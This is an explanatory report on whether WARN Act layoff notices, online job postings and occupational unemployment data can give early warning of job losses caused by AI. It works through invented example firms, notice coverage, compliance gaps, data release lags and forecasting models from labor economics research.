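# Layoff notices, job postings and occupational data as early warnings of job loss from AI

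## What the records are and what a warning would have to show

In the United States, the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act, which took effect in February 1989, usually requires employers to give 60 days' written notice before they close a plant or lay off a large number of workers. States keep these WARN notices, and many post them online. Job advertisements are also public. Federal agencies and private payroll companies frequently count how many people work in each occupation and how many have started drawing unemployment benefits.

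Since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, economists have searched records like these for displacement by artificial intelligence. Displacement means the loss of work, or of openings that would otherwise have existed, because a technology now does the task. Most of this research looks back over several years of data. An early warning has to come before the loss is complete and rely on only the latest figures, some of which are provisional.

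### Three kinds of record

Layoff notices are the only one of these records that employers must file before the layoffs happen. In *Using Advance Layoff Notices as a Labor Market Indicator*, Lunsford, Krolikowski and Yang (2019) counted more than 2,700 notices for 2018, affecting almost 290,000 workers. They knew of no earlier analyst who had used the notices to gauge the state of the labor market. A typical notice gives the employer's name and address, the filing date, the expected layoff date and an estimate of how many workers will lose their jobs. A state's WARN layoffs for a month are the sum of those estimates, whether or not the employers carry out the layoffs. Notices don't usually include the workers' occupations or the cause of the layoffs, and the law exempts small employers and small layoffs. The notices that are filed can be precise. General Motors closed its plant in Lordstown,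 Ohio, on March 8, 2019, three months after giving notice that about 1,600 people would lose their jobs. In the week ending March 9, new unemployment claims in Ohio rose by about 1,500 relative to the previous four weeks.

Online job postings show what employers are looking for. The best-known public series comes from Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, which counts postings daily, averages the counts over the previous seven days and adjusts for the season. The index is set to 100 for February 1, 2020, just before the pandemic, so a reading of 101 means one percent more postings than on that day. Indeed Hiring Lab also sorts postings into occupational sectors by job title, so readers can track software development separately from nursing. However, some postings never lead to a hire.

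Occupational data includes unemployment claims, surveys and payroll records sorted by the kind of work people do. Every month the states report to the federal Department of Labor on the people drawing unemployment benefits, and the resulting series, *Characteristics of the Insured Unemployed (ETA-203)*, breaks them down by occupation and industry. In *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) divide the number of claimants from an occupation by the number of people employed in it, for each state and month. They call the result unemployment risk, and it approximates the chance that a worker in that occupation is claiming benefits. The occupations are sorted into only 22 major groups, so programmers and statisticians fall into the same one. Surveys use more detailed occupations but are slower or have smaller samples. Payroll records, such as those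 of the payroll processor ADP, combine exact job titles with workers' ages, but they are privately owned. To relate any of this data to AI, researchers rank occupations by an AI exposure score, an estimate of how much of the work AI could do or is doing.

### One firm, two channels

Larkfield is an invented insurer with 240 employees at a single site, 150 of them on a support desk that answers customers' questions. In the spring of 2026 it buys an AI system that handles the routine questions. On August 3 it files a WARN notice that 90 support jobs will end on October 2, and it dismisses 90 people on that date. These dismissals are the layoff channel of displacement. Over the following year, 24 of the remaining 60 support workers resign through ordinary turnover. Larkfield used to advertise every such vacancy within days, but now it advertises none. Leaving these jobs unfilled is the hiring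 channel, and it shrinks the desk to 36 people without further dismissals.

The dismissals appear first in the notice, then in initial claims (the weekly count of new applications for unemployment insurance), and then in the state's breakdown of claimants by occupation, where Larkfield's former staff are counted in the large group for office and administrative support. If the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) samples the firm, its Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS) also records the dismissals as layoffs. Job postings may not change at all.

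The unfilled vacancies leave almost the opposite pattern. Larkfield does not have to give notice when it decides not to hire, and the 24 people who resigned generally cannot claim benefits. JOLTS would count 24 resignations and no replacement hires, the postings index would be missing 24 advertisements, and a payroll processor's data would show headcount gradually falling. The loss falls on people who might have been hired into those jobs, some of them new graduates. As Frank and colleagues point out, recent graduates may not qualify for benefits and may have no previous occupation to put on a claim, so a measure built from claims misses them.

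The hiring channel is also hard to measure because it consists of hires that were never made. An analyst can count 90 dismissals, but to count 24 missing advertisements, the analyst has to estimate how many Larkfield would have placed without the AI system, and that estimate can be wrong.

Suppose the state posts Larkfield's notice on its website on August 10. The publication lag, the time between an event and the release of the data recording it, is then seven days. The lead time is the time from when someone can first read the signal to when the predicted event occurs. Here it runs from August 10 to October 2, or 53 days. If the state instead posted the notice a month after receiving it, the lead time would fall to about 30 days, even though the employer had acted no differently.

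Coverage is the share of the relevant events or workers that a source records. Larkfield's desk lost 114 jobs and the notice listed 90, so the notice's coverage is 79 percent. If the firm had dismissed 45 people in October, federal law would have required no notice and coverage would have been zero.

Attribution means establishing that AI, and not something else, caused the change. If Larkfield also lost its largest corporate client in July 2026, the notice would look the same. Attribution would then require working out how many of the 90 would have kept their jobs if the firm had never bought the system, and the chief executive's own account would not be enough to establish that.

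A warning is a false alarm if the event it predicted doesn't happen. If Larkfield won a new contract in September and kept all 90 people, a forecast of 90 layoffs based on its notice would be a false alarm. If the 90 lost their jobs entirely because of the lost client, a forecast of layoffs would be correct, but a forecast of displacement by AI would be a false alarm. Lunsford, Krolikowski and Yang report that their national index of notices gave few false positives for recessions, but they tested it on the same data they used to build it. A recession is also a much larger and better-defined event than displacement in a few occupations.

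### When each record appears

Two of the sources come out within a week of the period they cover. The Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Weekly Claims* (2025) came out on a Thursday with figures for the week ending the previous Saturday, and the release of December 3, 2026 followed the same schedule. *Job Postings on Indeed in the United States* (2026), on the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's data service, FRED, had data through September 18 on September 23. The official surveys take longer. The BLS (2026) calendar scheduled October's JOLTS for December 1 and November's Employment Situation, usually called the jobs report, for December 4. The jobs report combines a survey of employers, which provides the payroll count, with a survey of households, which provides the unemployment rate. Under the BLS rule, it typically comes out on the third Friday after the week containing the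 12th.

| Record | Period in a recent release | Release date | Delay | Sorted by occupation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WARN notices | Each notice as filed | Each state's own schedule | Varies by state | Not usually |
| Indeed postings | Days to September 18, 2026 | By September 23, 2026 | About 5 days | Yes, by job title |
| Initial claims | Week ending November 28, 2026 | December 3, 2026 | 5 days | No |
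| Household survey | Week containing November 12, 2026 | December 4, 2026 | About 3 weeks | Yes, from a small sample |
| JOLTS | October 2026 | December 1, 2026 | 1 month | No |
| Annual occupational employment | May 2025 | May 15, 2026 | About 1 year | Yes, about 830 occupations |

Larkfield's 90 workers lose their jobs on October 2 and apply for benefits the following week. The initial claims figures covering that week would come out on October 15, the October unemployment rate on November 6 and the October JOLTS estimates on December 1. The states' breakdown of October claimants by occupation would reach the Department of Labor by November 20, since the Department's *UI Report Handbook No.401* makes it due by the 20th of the following month. JOLTS would come out 60 days after the layoff and 120 days after the notice. It also wouldn't show that the jobs were on a support desk, because BLS's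 *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026) divides its estimates by industry and size of establishment.

The annual occupational figures are the most detailed, but they come out far too slowly to warn anyone. BLS's *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) published the estimates for May 2025 a year later, partly because the federal shutdown of October and November 2025 delayed the work. The previous edition, BLS's *Occupational Employment and Wages Summary* (2025), had taken eleven months. On that pace, the May 2027 estimates, the first to postdate Larkfield's layoffs, would come out in the spring of 2028. Even those would not show the change clearly, because BLS estimates the mix of occupations from six rounds of the survey spread over three years. The oldest round in the May 2025 figures dates from November 2022, the month ChatGPT was released.

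Layoff notices have no national timetable. Lunsford, Krolikowski and Yang treat a state's count for a month as complete only once they see a notice from a later month, which can take several months in a small state. A large notice may therefore be available to read immediately while the state's total for that month is still uncertain. Unlike the official surveys, notices and job postings don't depend on Congress funding the federal government, because notices go to state offices and the job-posting data belong to a company. TradingView's *Schedule for US economic data delayed by government shutdown* listed no separate JOLTS report for September 2025 and no jobs report for October 2025.

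### What a usable warning must answer

Someone who receives a warning needs to know whether something is happening, whether AI is the cause, and whether there is still time to act.

Data released over four days in early December 2026 gave conflicting signs of whether something was happening to jobs. On Tuesday, Irwin (2026), in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*, reported that the rate of openings had reached 4.6 percent in October, its highest since May 2024. Finance and insurance had added 162,000 openings and professional and business services 108,000, and these are among the fields that seem most vulnerable to AI. On Thursday, ABC News' *US unemployment claims tumble to 181,000, lowest since 1969* (2026) reported the drop in claims, along with one economist's caution that seasonal adjustment is unreliable around Thanksgiving. Friday's jobs report showed that employers had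 cut 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected a gain of 90,000. Revisions took another 78,000 off the previous two months, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). The jobs report also showed the unemployment rate falling to 4.03 percent, and Berger (2026), in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*, attributed the payroll decline to ordinary noise in monthly data. A warning tied to falling payrolls would have been triggered that Friday, but one tied to unemployment claims or to openings in white-collar industries would not.

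Layoffs stood at 1 percent of employment in October, near a historic low, and hires at only 3.4 percent. Economists call this a low-hire, low-fire market, and ABC News noted that young people trying to enter it can struggle to find work. A warning system based only on layoff notices and unemployment claims could miss displacement that happens through unfilled vacancies. But slow hiring is not by itself evidence of displacement by AI, because it has many ordinary causes, including high interest rates.

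Whether AI is the cause is the hardest of the three questions to answer from these records. According to a Brookings review of the research, AI-exposed occupations also differ from others in how much employers over-hired during the pandemic, how easily people can work from home, exposure to tariffs, and reliance on immigrant workers, and any of these differences could explain a divergence between the two groups. Companies' own explanations are also suspect, according to the review, because blaming AI for layoffs makes a chief executive look better than admitting to over-hiring. Frank and colleagues found that unemployment risk rose in exposed occupations, but the rise began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release. A warning based on that rise would have been right that conditions were worsening in the expected occupations, but quite possibly wrong about the cause.

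How early a warning must come depends on who is using it. State workforce agencies send rapid response teams to places such as Lordstown to help people find new work, retrain and understand their benefits. Fifty-three days of warning is useful to these agencies, and the cause of the layoffs hardly matters to them, because a dismissed support worker needs much the same help either way. Forecasters are often trying to predict an official statistic. Initial claims on October 15 come too late for Larkfield's staff but are still early for forecasters, because the October unemployment rate comes out 22 days later. Legislators need far more warning, since a retraining fund or a change to unemployment insurance can take a session or more to pass. A mistake about the cause also matters most for them, because a program for workers displaced by AI would do little about layoffs caused by high interest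 rates.

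## Collecting layoff notices and measuring what they miss

Larkfield had to file its notice because it employs more than 100 people and dismissed more than a third of them at once. A slightly different layoff would have left no public record. Anyone who uses notices as a warning therefore needs to know which layoffs the law covers and how often employers comply.

### The federal rule

The U.S. *Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act* defines an employer as a business with at least 100 employees, excluding part-timers, or at least 100 employees, including part-timers, who together work at least 4,000 hours a week. Part-timers include people who average under 20 hours a week or have worked for the firm for less than six of the past 12 months. A full-time worker hired in the spring therefore counts as a part-timer that summer and is excluded from the first threshold.

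Employers must give notice of two kinds of event. In a plant closing, a site or an operating unit within it shuts down, and at least 50 people there lose their jobs within 30 days. In a mass layoff, the site or unit keeps running, but at least 500 people at a single site lose their jobs within 30 days, or 50 to 499 people if they make up at least 33 percent of the employees there. The 33 percent condition, known as the one-third rule, doesn't apply to closings. Closings outside factories count too. *The Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act (WARN)* (2008), a Congressional Research Service report, gives a photocopying department as an example of an operating unit and adds that a unit counts as shut even if a few people stay on.

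The employer must send the notice to the workers or their union, to the state and to the local government's chief elected official. It doesn't send the notice to the federal government, so researchers have to gather notices state by state.

An employer can give less than 60 days' notice in three situations. A failing company may delay notice of a closing while it seeks money or business that might save the site, if it reasonably believes that notice would scare off the lender or customer. Any employer may also give shorter notice if a natural disaster caused the layoffs, or if it could not reasonably have foreseen their cause. One of the Congressional Research Service's examples of an unforeseeable cause is a major client suddenly canceling a contract. Larkfield might have been able to give only a few days' warning if its layoffs came from losing its largest client, but it would have a much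 weaker case if they came from an AI system that it had spent months buying and installing. Some layoffs need no notice at all, including those at the end of a project whose staff knew from the start that the work was temporary.

No agency enforces these requirements. Workers, their unions and local governments can sue in federal court, and an employer that loses owes each worker up to 60 days of back pay and benefits. It may also owe the local government up to $500 a day. The court cannot stop the layoff. Wages paid during the violation reduce what the employer owes, so employers may be tempted to dismiss people immediately and pay them for the 60 days. Employers and workers' representatives described this practice to Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office). They also described employers who ask staff to sign away their right to notice,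 sometimes in exchange for severance. GAO's *The Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act* (2003) points out that workers may be paid in both cases, but the state is less likely to learn of the layoff in time to help them. The state's website would not show a notice either.

### Layoffs that leave no notice

Tarnbrook, another invented insurer, has 1,400 employees at one site, 700 of them in customer support. It buys the same AI system as Larkfield and dismisses 450 support workers on the same day. That is five times as many as Larkfield dismisses, but Tarnbrook owes no notice because 450 is fewer than 500 and only 32 percent of its staff. Larkfield has to file because its 90 dismissals are 37.5 percent of its staff. Of the 540 dismissals at the two firms, only 90, or 17 percent, appear in the public record. Tarnbrook would have to file if it dismissed 12 more people, which would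 bring the total to 33 percent of its staff, or if it closed the whole support department, which would count as a plant closing. An employer can therefore replace most of a large department with AI without filing a notice.

Employers can also spread out the cuts. Federal law adds together smaller layoffs at the same site within any 90-day period, unless the employer shows that they had separate causes. If Larkfield dismissed 45 people on October 2 and 45 more on January 8, the two rounds would be 98 days apart and neither would reach 50. Lawyers told GAO that some employers time their layoffs this way. Layoffs may also be getting smaller for other reasons. Glassdoor's chief economist, Daniel Zhao, told Fortune (2025) that companies were replacing large one-off layoffs with rolling and sometimes smaller ones. If that continues, notices will record a falling share of layoffs even if the total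 stays the same.

Layoff notices never include attrition, because the Act excludes resignations and retirements. The 24 support workers who left Larkfield without being replaced would not count even if they had all left in the same month.

Layoffs of contractors may appear under another company's name or not at all. If an outside agency employed Larkfield's support staff, Larkfield would owe them no notice when it ended the contract. The agency would have to apply the thresholds to its own workforce, and any notice would carry its name. Some agencies do file notices. *List of companies laying off employees in December* (Blake, 2026) names Full Steam Staffing among the employers with the largest cuts planned for that month. An analyst searching for insurers would not find a notice filed by an agency.

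It is less clear how to count remote workers, because the Act counts job losses at a single site and its text does not mention people who work from home. If they are counted at the office they report to, they are treated like anyone else there. If each home is a separate site, a firm could dismiss hundreds of them without reaching 50 job losses at any site. *WARNing* (2025), from the workforce data company Revelio Labs, lists remote and gig work among the unsettled problems in deciding what counts as a layoff.

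### From state websites to a monthly series

Krolikowski and Lunsford (2022), in *Advance Layoff Notices and Aggregate Job Loss*, assembled almost 75,000 notices covering more than 8 million workers, extending work they published with Yang in 2019. They collect new notices from state websites twice a month, using programs to read the pages where a state offers no convenient file. They searched internet archives and asked state officials for older notices. California's site, for example, went back only to 2014, but archived copies extended the series back to 2006.

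The next step is to remove revised notices, so that the same workers aren't counted twice. Krolikowski and Lunsford keep the original, which is available sooner. Six of their states label revisions. For the others they use two tests, developed on Wisconsin's records, where revisions are labeled. They drop a notice if the same company filed one the day before, or if it gives exactly the same number of workers as an earlier notice from the same establishment. Suppose Larkfield postpones its layoff by a month and files again for 90 workers. The second test would remove the new notice. But if Larkfield files again on August 20 because the number has risen to 100, neither test would remove it, and the series will show 190 workers unless the state labels the revision. The two tests never remove more than 3 percent of a state's notices.

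Krolikowski and Lunsford then add up the workers by state and month, using the date of the notice, not the layoff. Larkfield's 90 workers count toward August, although they keep their jobs until October. Georgia and Nebraska don't record notice dates, so their notices can't be used.

Layoffs also follow the calendar, and a warning should not go off every January. For each state, the researchers split the logarithm of the monthly count into three parts:

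ln(WARN layoffs) = trend + seasonal + irregular

The trend moves slowly, and the irregular part is whatever is left over. The seasonal part repeats roughly every year, though it can change gradually, and its values over any 12 months add up to about zero. Subtracting the seasonal part gives the adjusted series. If the seasonal part for January is 0.2, the time of year raises the raw count by about 22 percent, so a count of 1,220 becomes about 1,000 after adjustment. Because zero has no logarithm, the method treats a month without notices as missing data, which loses real information in small states.

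Because of these requirements, the researchers use only 28 states in their analysis, though they publish figures for 33. Ten others had records they could not fully obtain or update, Massachusetts had no historical data, four had too short a history for seasonal adjustment, and five more had too many months with no notices. The 28 states accounted for almost 85 percent of national initial unemployment claims in 2018, so the gaps matter less for tracking layoffs nationally than for tracking them in Boston or Atlanta.

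States also report late, so the latest month's figures come in gradually. By January 15, 2020, the researchers had complete December figures for 23 of 27 states, including nearly all the large ones. Even a complete count can jump because of one employer. On January 1, 2003, United Airlines filed two notices covering almost 20,000 workers around Chicago, roughly 12 times the monthly average for all of Illinois.

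### Public data, private trackers and recent totals

Krolikowski and Lunsford (2026), in *Advance Layoff Notice Data from the WARN Act*, make the resulting dataset public on the research archive openICPSR, where version 104 appeared on June 1, 2026. One file gives the number of workers by state and month, without seasonal adjustment. Another gives national series, including a simple sum for a group of states with complete data since January 2006. That group can change between updates, so totals from different versions may not cover the same states. The archive keeps old versions, so an analyst can see what the data showed on a given date.

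The dataset doesn't name employers, but private trackers do. Sixty Days Out, a newsletter for recruiters, covers 41 states and Washington, D.C. It flags repeat and amended notices, and it lists job titles where a state publishes the employer's letter. Those titles are especially useful because the standard notice fields don't show which jobs are being cut. Revelio Labs' *Mass-layoff Notices* (2026) sorts workers by sector and state, and its April figures came out on May 7. Trackers can also list cuts by the date they take effect. Blake used one, WARNTracker.com, to report on November 30 that more than 4,000 workers were due to lose their jobs in December. Two employers, Dreyer's Grand Ice Cream and Comcast, accounted for 3,221 of them.

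The trackers report very different totals. In February 2026, the data vendor WARN Firehose (2026) counted 804,167 affected workers for 2025. In March, another of its pages, *WARN Act Layoff Reports*, gave 472,310 for the same year. A rival tracker's page, LayoffAlert's *2026 Layoffs* (2026), gave 311,811.

| Count for 2025 | Notices | Workers | Workers per notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| WARN Firehose, February 2026 | 8,756 | 804,167 | 92 |
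| WARN Firehose, March 2026 | 4,917 | 472,310 | 96 |
| LayoffAlert | 3,408 | 311,811 | 91 |

The average notice is about the same size in all three counts, so the counts differ almost entirely in how many notices they include. We would expect this if the trackers cover different states or treat duplicates and revisions differently.

Monthly totals from two trackers also conflict, and differences in dating may explain why. LayoffTracker's *Layoffs in 2026* (2026) lists April as the worst month so far, with 44,673 workers. WARN Firehose's *Monthly WARN Layoff Reports* lists 26,403 for April, the lowest of the first five months, and its highest month is January. Notices filed in the winter take effect in the spring, so the totals would differ in this way if LayoffTracker used layoff dates and WARN Firehose used notice dates.

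Comparing a source with its own past is safer. Bloomberg Government's *Notices of Impending Layoffs by US Companies Surged in October* (2025) reported that the Cleveland Fed researchers had counted 39,006 workers for October 2025. In data going back to 2006, the count had been higher only in May 2025 and in some months of 2008, 2009 and 2020. It covered 21 states, according to CCE Online News' *Layoff Notices Jump in October Across Much of the U.S*. WARN Firehose gives a larger figure for that October, 57,407, but its two highest months between May 2025 and May 2026 are also May and October 2025. By May 2026 its count had fallen to 27,122, less than half the figure a year earlier. Blake cites the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which counted 617,189 announced job cuts from January through October 2026, 44 percent fewer than in the same months of 2025. The best figures for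 the autumn of 2026 are local. Money Tracker Daily's *California Layoffs November 2026* (2026) cites the state's own report, which lists 622 notices covering 32,963 workers for July through November.

### What share of job loss the notices record

Between 1990 and 2019, firms with at least 100 workers accounted for 60 to 67 percent of employment, according to the census figures that Krolikowski and Lunsford use. The Act could therefore cover up to two-thirds of jobs, but the notices record a far smaller share of job losses. From 2014 to 2019, they covered about 270,000 workers a year in the states the researchers studied. Over roughly the same period, private employers laid off or discharged about 17 million people a year, and workers filed about 13 million initial unemployment claims a year.

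270,000 ÷ 17,000,000 ≈ 1.6 percent of layoffs and discharges

270,000 ÷ 13,000,000 ≈ 2.1 percent of initial claims

Krolikowski and Lunsford round these to 1.5 and 2 percent. The figures slightly understate the notices' share, because the 270,000 come from only some of the states while the other two numbers are national. Dividing by those states' 85 percent share of claims raises the results to about 1.9 and 2.4 percent. The figures also assume that everyone named in a notice lost their job, so they overstate the share if some did not. When the researchers looked for news coverage of the layoffs that Ohio employers had announced in 2018, they often found none, which could mean that the layoffs never happened or that no reporter wrote about them. Revelio Labs, using its own collection, estimates that notices cover between 1 and 6 percent of layoffs, with the peak in the pandemic year.

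Most of the 17 million were not eligible for a notice because they lost their jobs a few at a time, worked for small firms or were fired for cause. Mass layoffs are a fairer comparison. Until 2013 the BLS counted people who claimed unemployment benefits after layoffs that led to at least 50 claims from one establishment within five weeks. In the typical state and month, notices covered about 10 percent as many workers as that program did, which means they miss around nine in ten workers even in large layoffs.

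GAO's 2003 report shows why notices miss most large layoffs. The BLS had identified 8,350 mass layoffs and plant closings in 2001 that lasted more than 30 days. Only 1,974 of them, or 24 percent, appeared to meet the WARN Act's conditions for requiring notice. GAO then collected every notice the states had received that year, and the BLS matched them to the events. Employers had given notice of 717 of the 1,974 covered events, or 36 percent. That is 8.6 percent of all 8,350 events, close to the 10 percent that Krolikowski and Lunsford found using a different method.

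The Act covered 82 percent of closings, and employers gave notice of 46 percent of those, so about 38 percent of all closings were both covered and announced. It covered only 13 percent of mass layoffs, mainly because of the one-third rule, and employers gave notice of 26 percent of those, so only 3 or 4 percent of all mass layoffs were both covered and announced. This is a serious problem for anyone using notices to look for job loss from AI. A firm that automates part of its work will usually cut jobs in a department and keep the site open, and notices rarely record that kind of layoff.

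The one-third rule alone exempted layoffs affecting about 415,000 workers in 2001, and it had exempted many layoffs from the start. GAO (1993) found that 64 percent of layoffs of 50 or more people at firms with at least 100 workers were exempt in 1990. The rule exempted about a quarter of the 115 layoffs that affected 250 or more people.

GAO's matching was rough because the BLS data did not measure the Act's conditions directly and might have missed layoffs whose workers quickly found new jobs. Employers also filed 5,349 notices in 2001, far more than the 1,974 covered events, so many notices were for layoffs that the law did not require employers to announce. The true share of mass layoffs with a notice was therefore probably higher than 3 or 4 percent. Krolikowski and Lunsford found the same pattern in their data, where about 40 percent of employers that filed expected to lay off fewer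 than 50 people. Some were obeying stricter state laws, and others may have been unsure of the rules.

### Why more workers report notice than the filings suggest

Surveys of workers seem much more encouraging. *Advance Layoff Notice Provision and the WARN Act* (Fallick, Jacobs and Krolikowski, 2024) uses the Displaced Worker Survey, which the government adds to its household survey every two years. Among some 45,000 people who had lost jobs because of a closing, slack work or the elimination of their position, the share who had received at least 30 days' written notice rose from about 9 percent in 1990–91 to about 20 percent in 1992–93 and stayed near there through the 2022 survey. An earlier study by Addison and Blackburn found no increase, but its data stopped in 1991. Fallick and his coauthors suspect that employers took time to learn the rules and to believe that anyone would enforce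 them. Lawsuits started to increase in 1991, and the share of workers with notice rose soon afterward in every region, which supports their view that the Act was responsible.

The survey's 20 percent is more than ten times the 1.5 percent from the filings, but the two figures measure different things. The survey leaves out people fired for cause and those who expect their old job back within six months, so it divides by a much smaller number of job losses. It also counts more notices, since it requires only thirty days' warning and includes letters from small firms outside the Act, even if no state office receives a copy. If the 270,000 workers in the filings were the only ones with written notice, a 20 percent share would imply only 1.35 million displaced workers a year. The gap probably comes from both the smaller group and the unfiled letters, but the contribution of each can't be determined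 from either source. The lower figure is the relevant one for early warning, because forecasters can't see letters that went only to workers.

States have tried to close the gap with their own notice laws. Revelio Labs counts thirteen states with such laws, ten of them stricter than the federal Act. Illinois has covered smaller firms since 2005. But Fallick, Jacobs and Krolikowski compared three large states that had passed such laws with three that had not, and found that wider coverage had no discernible effect on the share of displaced workers who reported notice. They don't find this surprising, because the expansions were modest. The survey they used also has too few displaced workers in each state to reliably detect a small improvement. A law that brings in many notices for 20 or 30 workers each could make a state's list noticeably longer while barely changing the share of workers who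 get notice. New York also required longer notice, and the typical notice period in its filings rose from about 60 days to about 90.

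## How far ahead layoff notices run and how much they improve forecasts

Layoff notices record only about 2 percent of layoffs. They could still warn of the rest if employers file them early enough and filings rise and fall with total layoffs. Krolikowski and Lunsford tested both conditions, and the results were better for timing than for forecasting.

### How much notice employers give

Krolikowski and Lunsford counted the days between the date on each notice and the expected layoff. Before 2020, the most common notice period was 60 days, the legal minimum, and almost two-thirds of notices gave between 40 and 80 days. A smaller group gave around 90 days, because New York has required that much since February 2009, and another gave none, because the employers filed on the day they started dismissing people.

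The median notice period stayed near 60 days from 1996 through 2019, in recessions as well as expansions. The shorter notice periods varied much more. In many months a quarter of all notices gave about 30 days' warning or less, and in a few months a quarter gave almost none.

Employers give little or no notice when a shock takes them by surprise. The median notice period fell to 7 days in September 2001, after the terrorist attacks, and to about zero in March 2020. It stayed there through September 2020, when many employers filed notices for layoffs they had made in March and had expected to be temporary. The median returned to 60 days in January 2021. According to Revelio Labs, over 60 percent of notices filed in 2024 gave at least 60 days, compared with 13 percent in 2020, though same-day notices were still common in 2023 and 2024.

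Layoffs caused by AI should usually come with full notice, because installing a system takes months. This is a guess, but Revelio Labs' industry figures are consistent with it. Median notice periods were above 60 days in health insurance, retail and wholesale, where Revelio says employers can plan further ahead. They ranged from 27 to 56 days in construction, facility management and logistics. The median also differed by state; it was 28 days in Mississippi and 92 in New Jersey.

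### From notice period to lead time

Delays in posting make the lead time shorter than the notice period. In 2020 California updated its list on the 10th and 25th of each month and published it within three business days. A notice that arrived just after one update was not added until the next, about two weeks later, so a 60-day notice period gave roughly 40 days of lead time.

Waiting for a monthly total takes longer still. Krolikowski and Lunsford have most states' figures for a month by the middle of the next one. By then, layoffs with 60 days' notice are between 15 and 45 days away, and layoffs with no notice happened two to six weeks ago. Larkfield's August 3 notice shows the difference:

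| What a forecaster reads | Date available | Relative to the layoff | Before the October unemployment rate | Before October JOLTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The notice on the state's website | August 10 | 53 days before | 88 days | 113 days |
| The monthly total of notices | About September 15 | 17 days before | 52 days | 77 days |
| Initial claims | October 15 | 13 days after | 22 days | 47 days |

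A state agency that wants to reach Larkfield's workers should therefore read individual notices, since the monthly total leaves it barely two weeks to do so. A forecaster can wait for the total, which comes out more than seven weeks before the unemployment rate it might help predict.

Revelio Labs says layoff notices can run up to five months ahead of labor market reports, but that is a best case. Larkfield's notice ran four months ahead of JOLTS, and a five-month lead would require something like New York's 90 days' notice.

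Publicly traded companies sometimes disclose layoffs in an 8-K filing, a report to the Securities and Exchange Commission about a major event, before they file a WARN notice. Crane, Green and colleagues (2024) found this in *Tracking Real Time Layoffs with SEC Filings* by linking layoffs reported in 8-K filings to WARN notices.

### Between the notice and the layoff

Some of the layoffs never happen. Fallick, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *Advance Layoff Notices and Worker Outcomes*, matched notices to Census Bureau employment records in Florida, North Carolina, Ohio, Pennsylvania and Texas, five large states with no notice laws of their own. They took each establishment's first notice, provided that it listed at least 50 workers and came before the layoff date, and calculated:

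share carried out = largest fall in employment over the next six months ÷ workers listed in the notice

If Larkfield goes from 240 employees to 150, the share is 90 ÷ 90, or 1. If it dismisses only 30 people, the share is 0.33. Fallick and colleagues conclude that many layoffs announced in notices don't happen. Their slides mark "~40%" on the chart of results without defining it, so it can't be used as a false alarm rate. The measure can also be wrong because resignations make a canceled layoff look as if it went ahead, or because hiring in another department hides a real one.

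Other workers find new jobs before the layoff date. Revelio Labs found that each extra day in the median notice period was associated with a 0.08-percentage-point increase in the share of departing workers who started a new job within a month of the notice. If the relationship is causal, which a correlation can't establish, 60 extra days of notice would raise that share by about 5 percentage points.

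Research abroad also finds that notice laws help workers. Canada and Western Europe have had such laws since the 1970s, and Fallick and colleagues cite a study in which Canadian workers covered by them found new jobs sooner than workers who were not. In 2024, Stockholm University reported the findings of four economists under the title *Longer layoff notices boost job quality and cut unemployment, but hurt productivity*. This complicates forecasting, because the better a notice law works for workers, the fewer of them go on to claim benefits or count as unemployed. A notice in a country with long notice periods may therefore predict less unemployment than the same notice in the United States.

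### What notices predict within a state

Krolikowski and Lunsford's first formal test asks whether a rise in a state's notices predicts what happens there over the following two months. It uses 28 states and data from 1990 through 2019:

outcome this month = state's usual level + β₁ × (WARN layoffs last month) + β₂ × (WARN layoffs two months ago) + controls + error

The outcome is initial claims, the change in the unemployment rate or the change in private employment. The controls are the previous two months' values of all three, so β₁ and β₂ measure what notices add to figures that forecasters already have. Larger states get more weight.

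Suppose notices in a state cover 1,000 more workers than usual this month. This is a big increase for most states. In Wisconsin, for example, notices cover 643 workers in the median month. The test then predicts 63 more initial claims in each week of the next month, or about 270 over the month. The estimate for the month after that is slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero, which is odd because most notices give two months' warning.

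Krolikowski and Lunsford call the 270 small compared with a monthly average of about 10,000 claims per state. The effect is probably even smaller than they say, because the 10,000 looks like a weekly figure. These states' share of the 13 million claims a year nationally works out to about 7,600 a week per state, or 33,000 a month, and the longer sample includes recessions, when claims were higher. If the 10,000 is weekly, it should be compared with the weekly figure of 63, which makes the increase 0.6 percent instead of 2.7 percent.

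The result is weaker for unemployment. Notices covering the same 1,000 workers predict a rise of 0.005 percentage points in the unemployment rate over two months, while the rate typically moves by 0.1 points in a single month. Tested together, the effects in the two months are not statistically distinguishable from zero (p = 0.15).

The result for private employment is by far the strongest. Its growth slows by about 2,100 jobs over the two months, compared with an average monthly gain of about 2,600. If notices predicted nothing, the chance of seeing such a pattern would be about two in a million. The slowdown is also more than twice the number of workers covered by the notices. Employers who file notices are probably cutting jobs at the same time as employers who don't have to file, so the notices partly measure the health of the state's whole economy.

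The estimate may not hold for job losses from AI. The test doesn't account for why employers cut jobs, and much of the variation in its data comes from recessions, when many firms cut at once. If Larkfield replaces 90 support workers in a good year, there is no reason to expect another 100 job losses elsewhere in the state.

### Building one national series

Krolikowski and Lunsford use a dynamic factor model, which estimates a single national influence from the movements that states have in common. A simple sum of the states' figures would jump whenever a new state's records began, since Michigan's start in 1990 and California's in 2006. It would also drop every month until the late states reported.

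They begin by putting the states on the same scale. For each one they take the logarithm of its seasonally adjusted count, subtract the state's average and divide by its standard deviation. The result, z, shows how unusual the month was for that state. The model has two equations:

z(state, month) = λ(state) × f(month) + e(state, month)

f(month) = A × f(previous month) + u(month)

In the first equation, f is the national level of notices, which the researchers call the WARN factor. The loading λ measures how strongly a state's notices move with f, and e is the part specific to that state in that month. In the second equation, each month's f is a fraction A of the previous month's value plus a new shock, u, which makes f persistent. If Illinois reports late, the model estimates f from the states that have reported.

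Nobody observes f, λ or A directly, so a computer estimates them. It starts from a rough guess at the loadings, uses it to estimate f, uses that f to improve the loadings, and repeats until the fit stops improving. The series starts in July 1996 with only five states.

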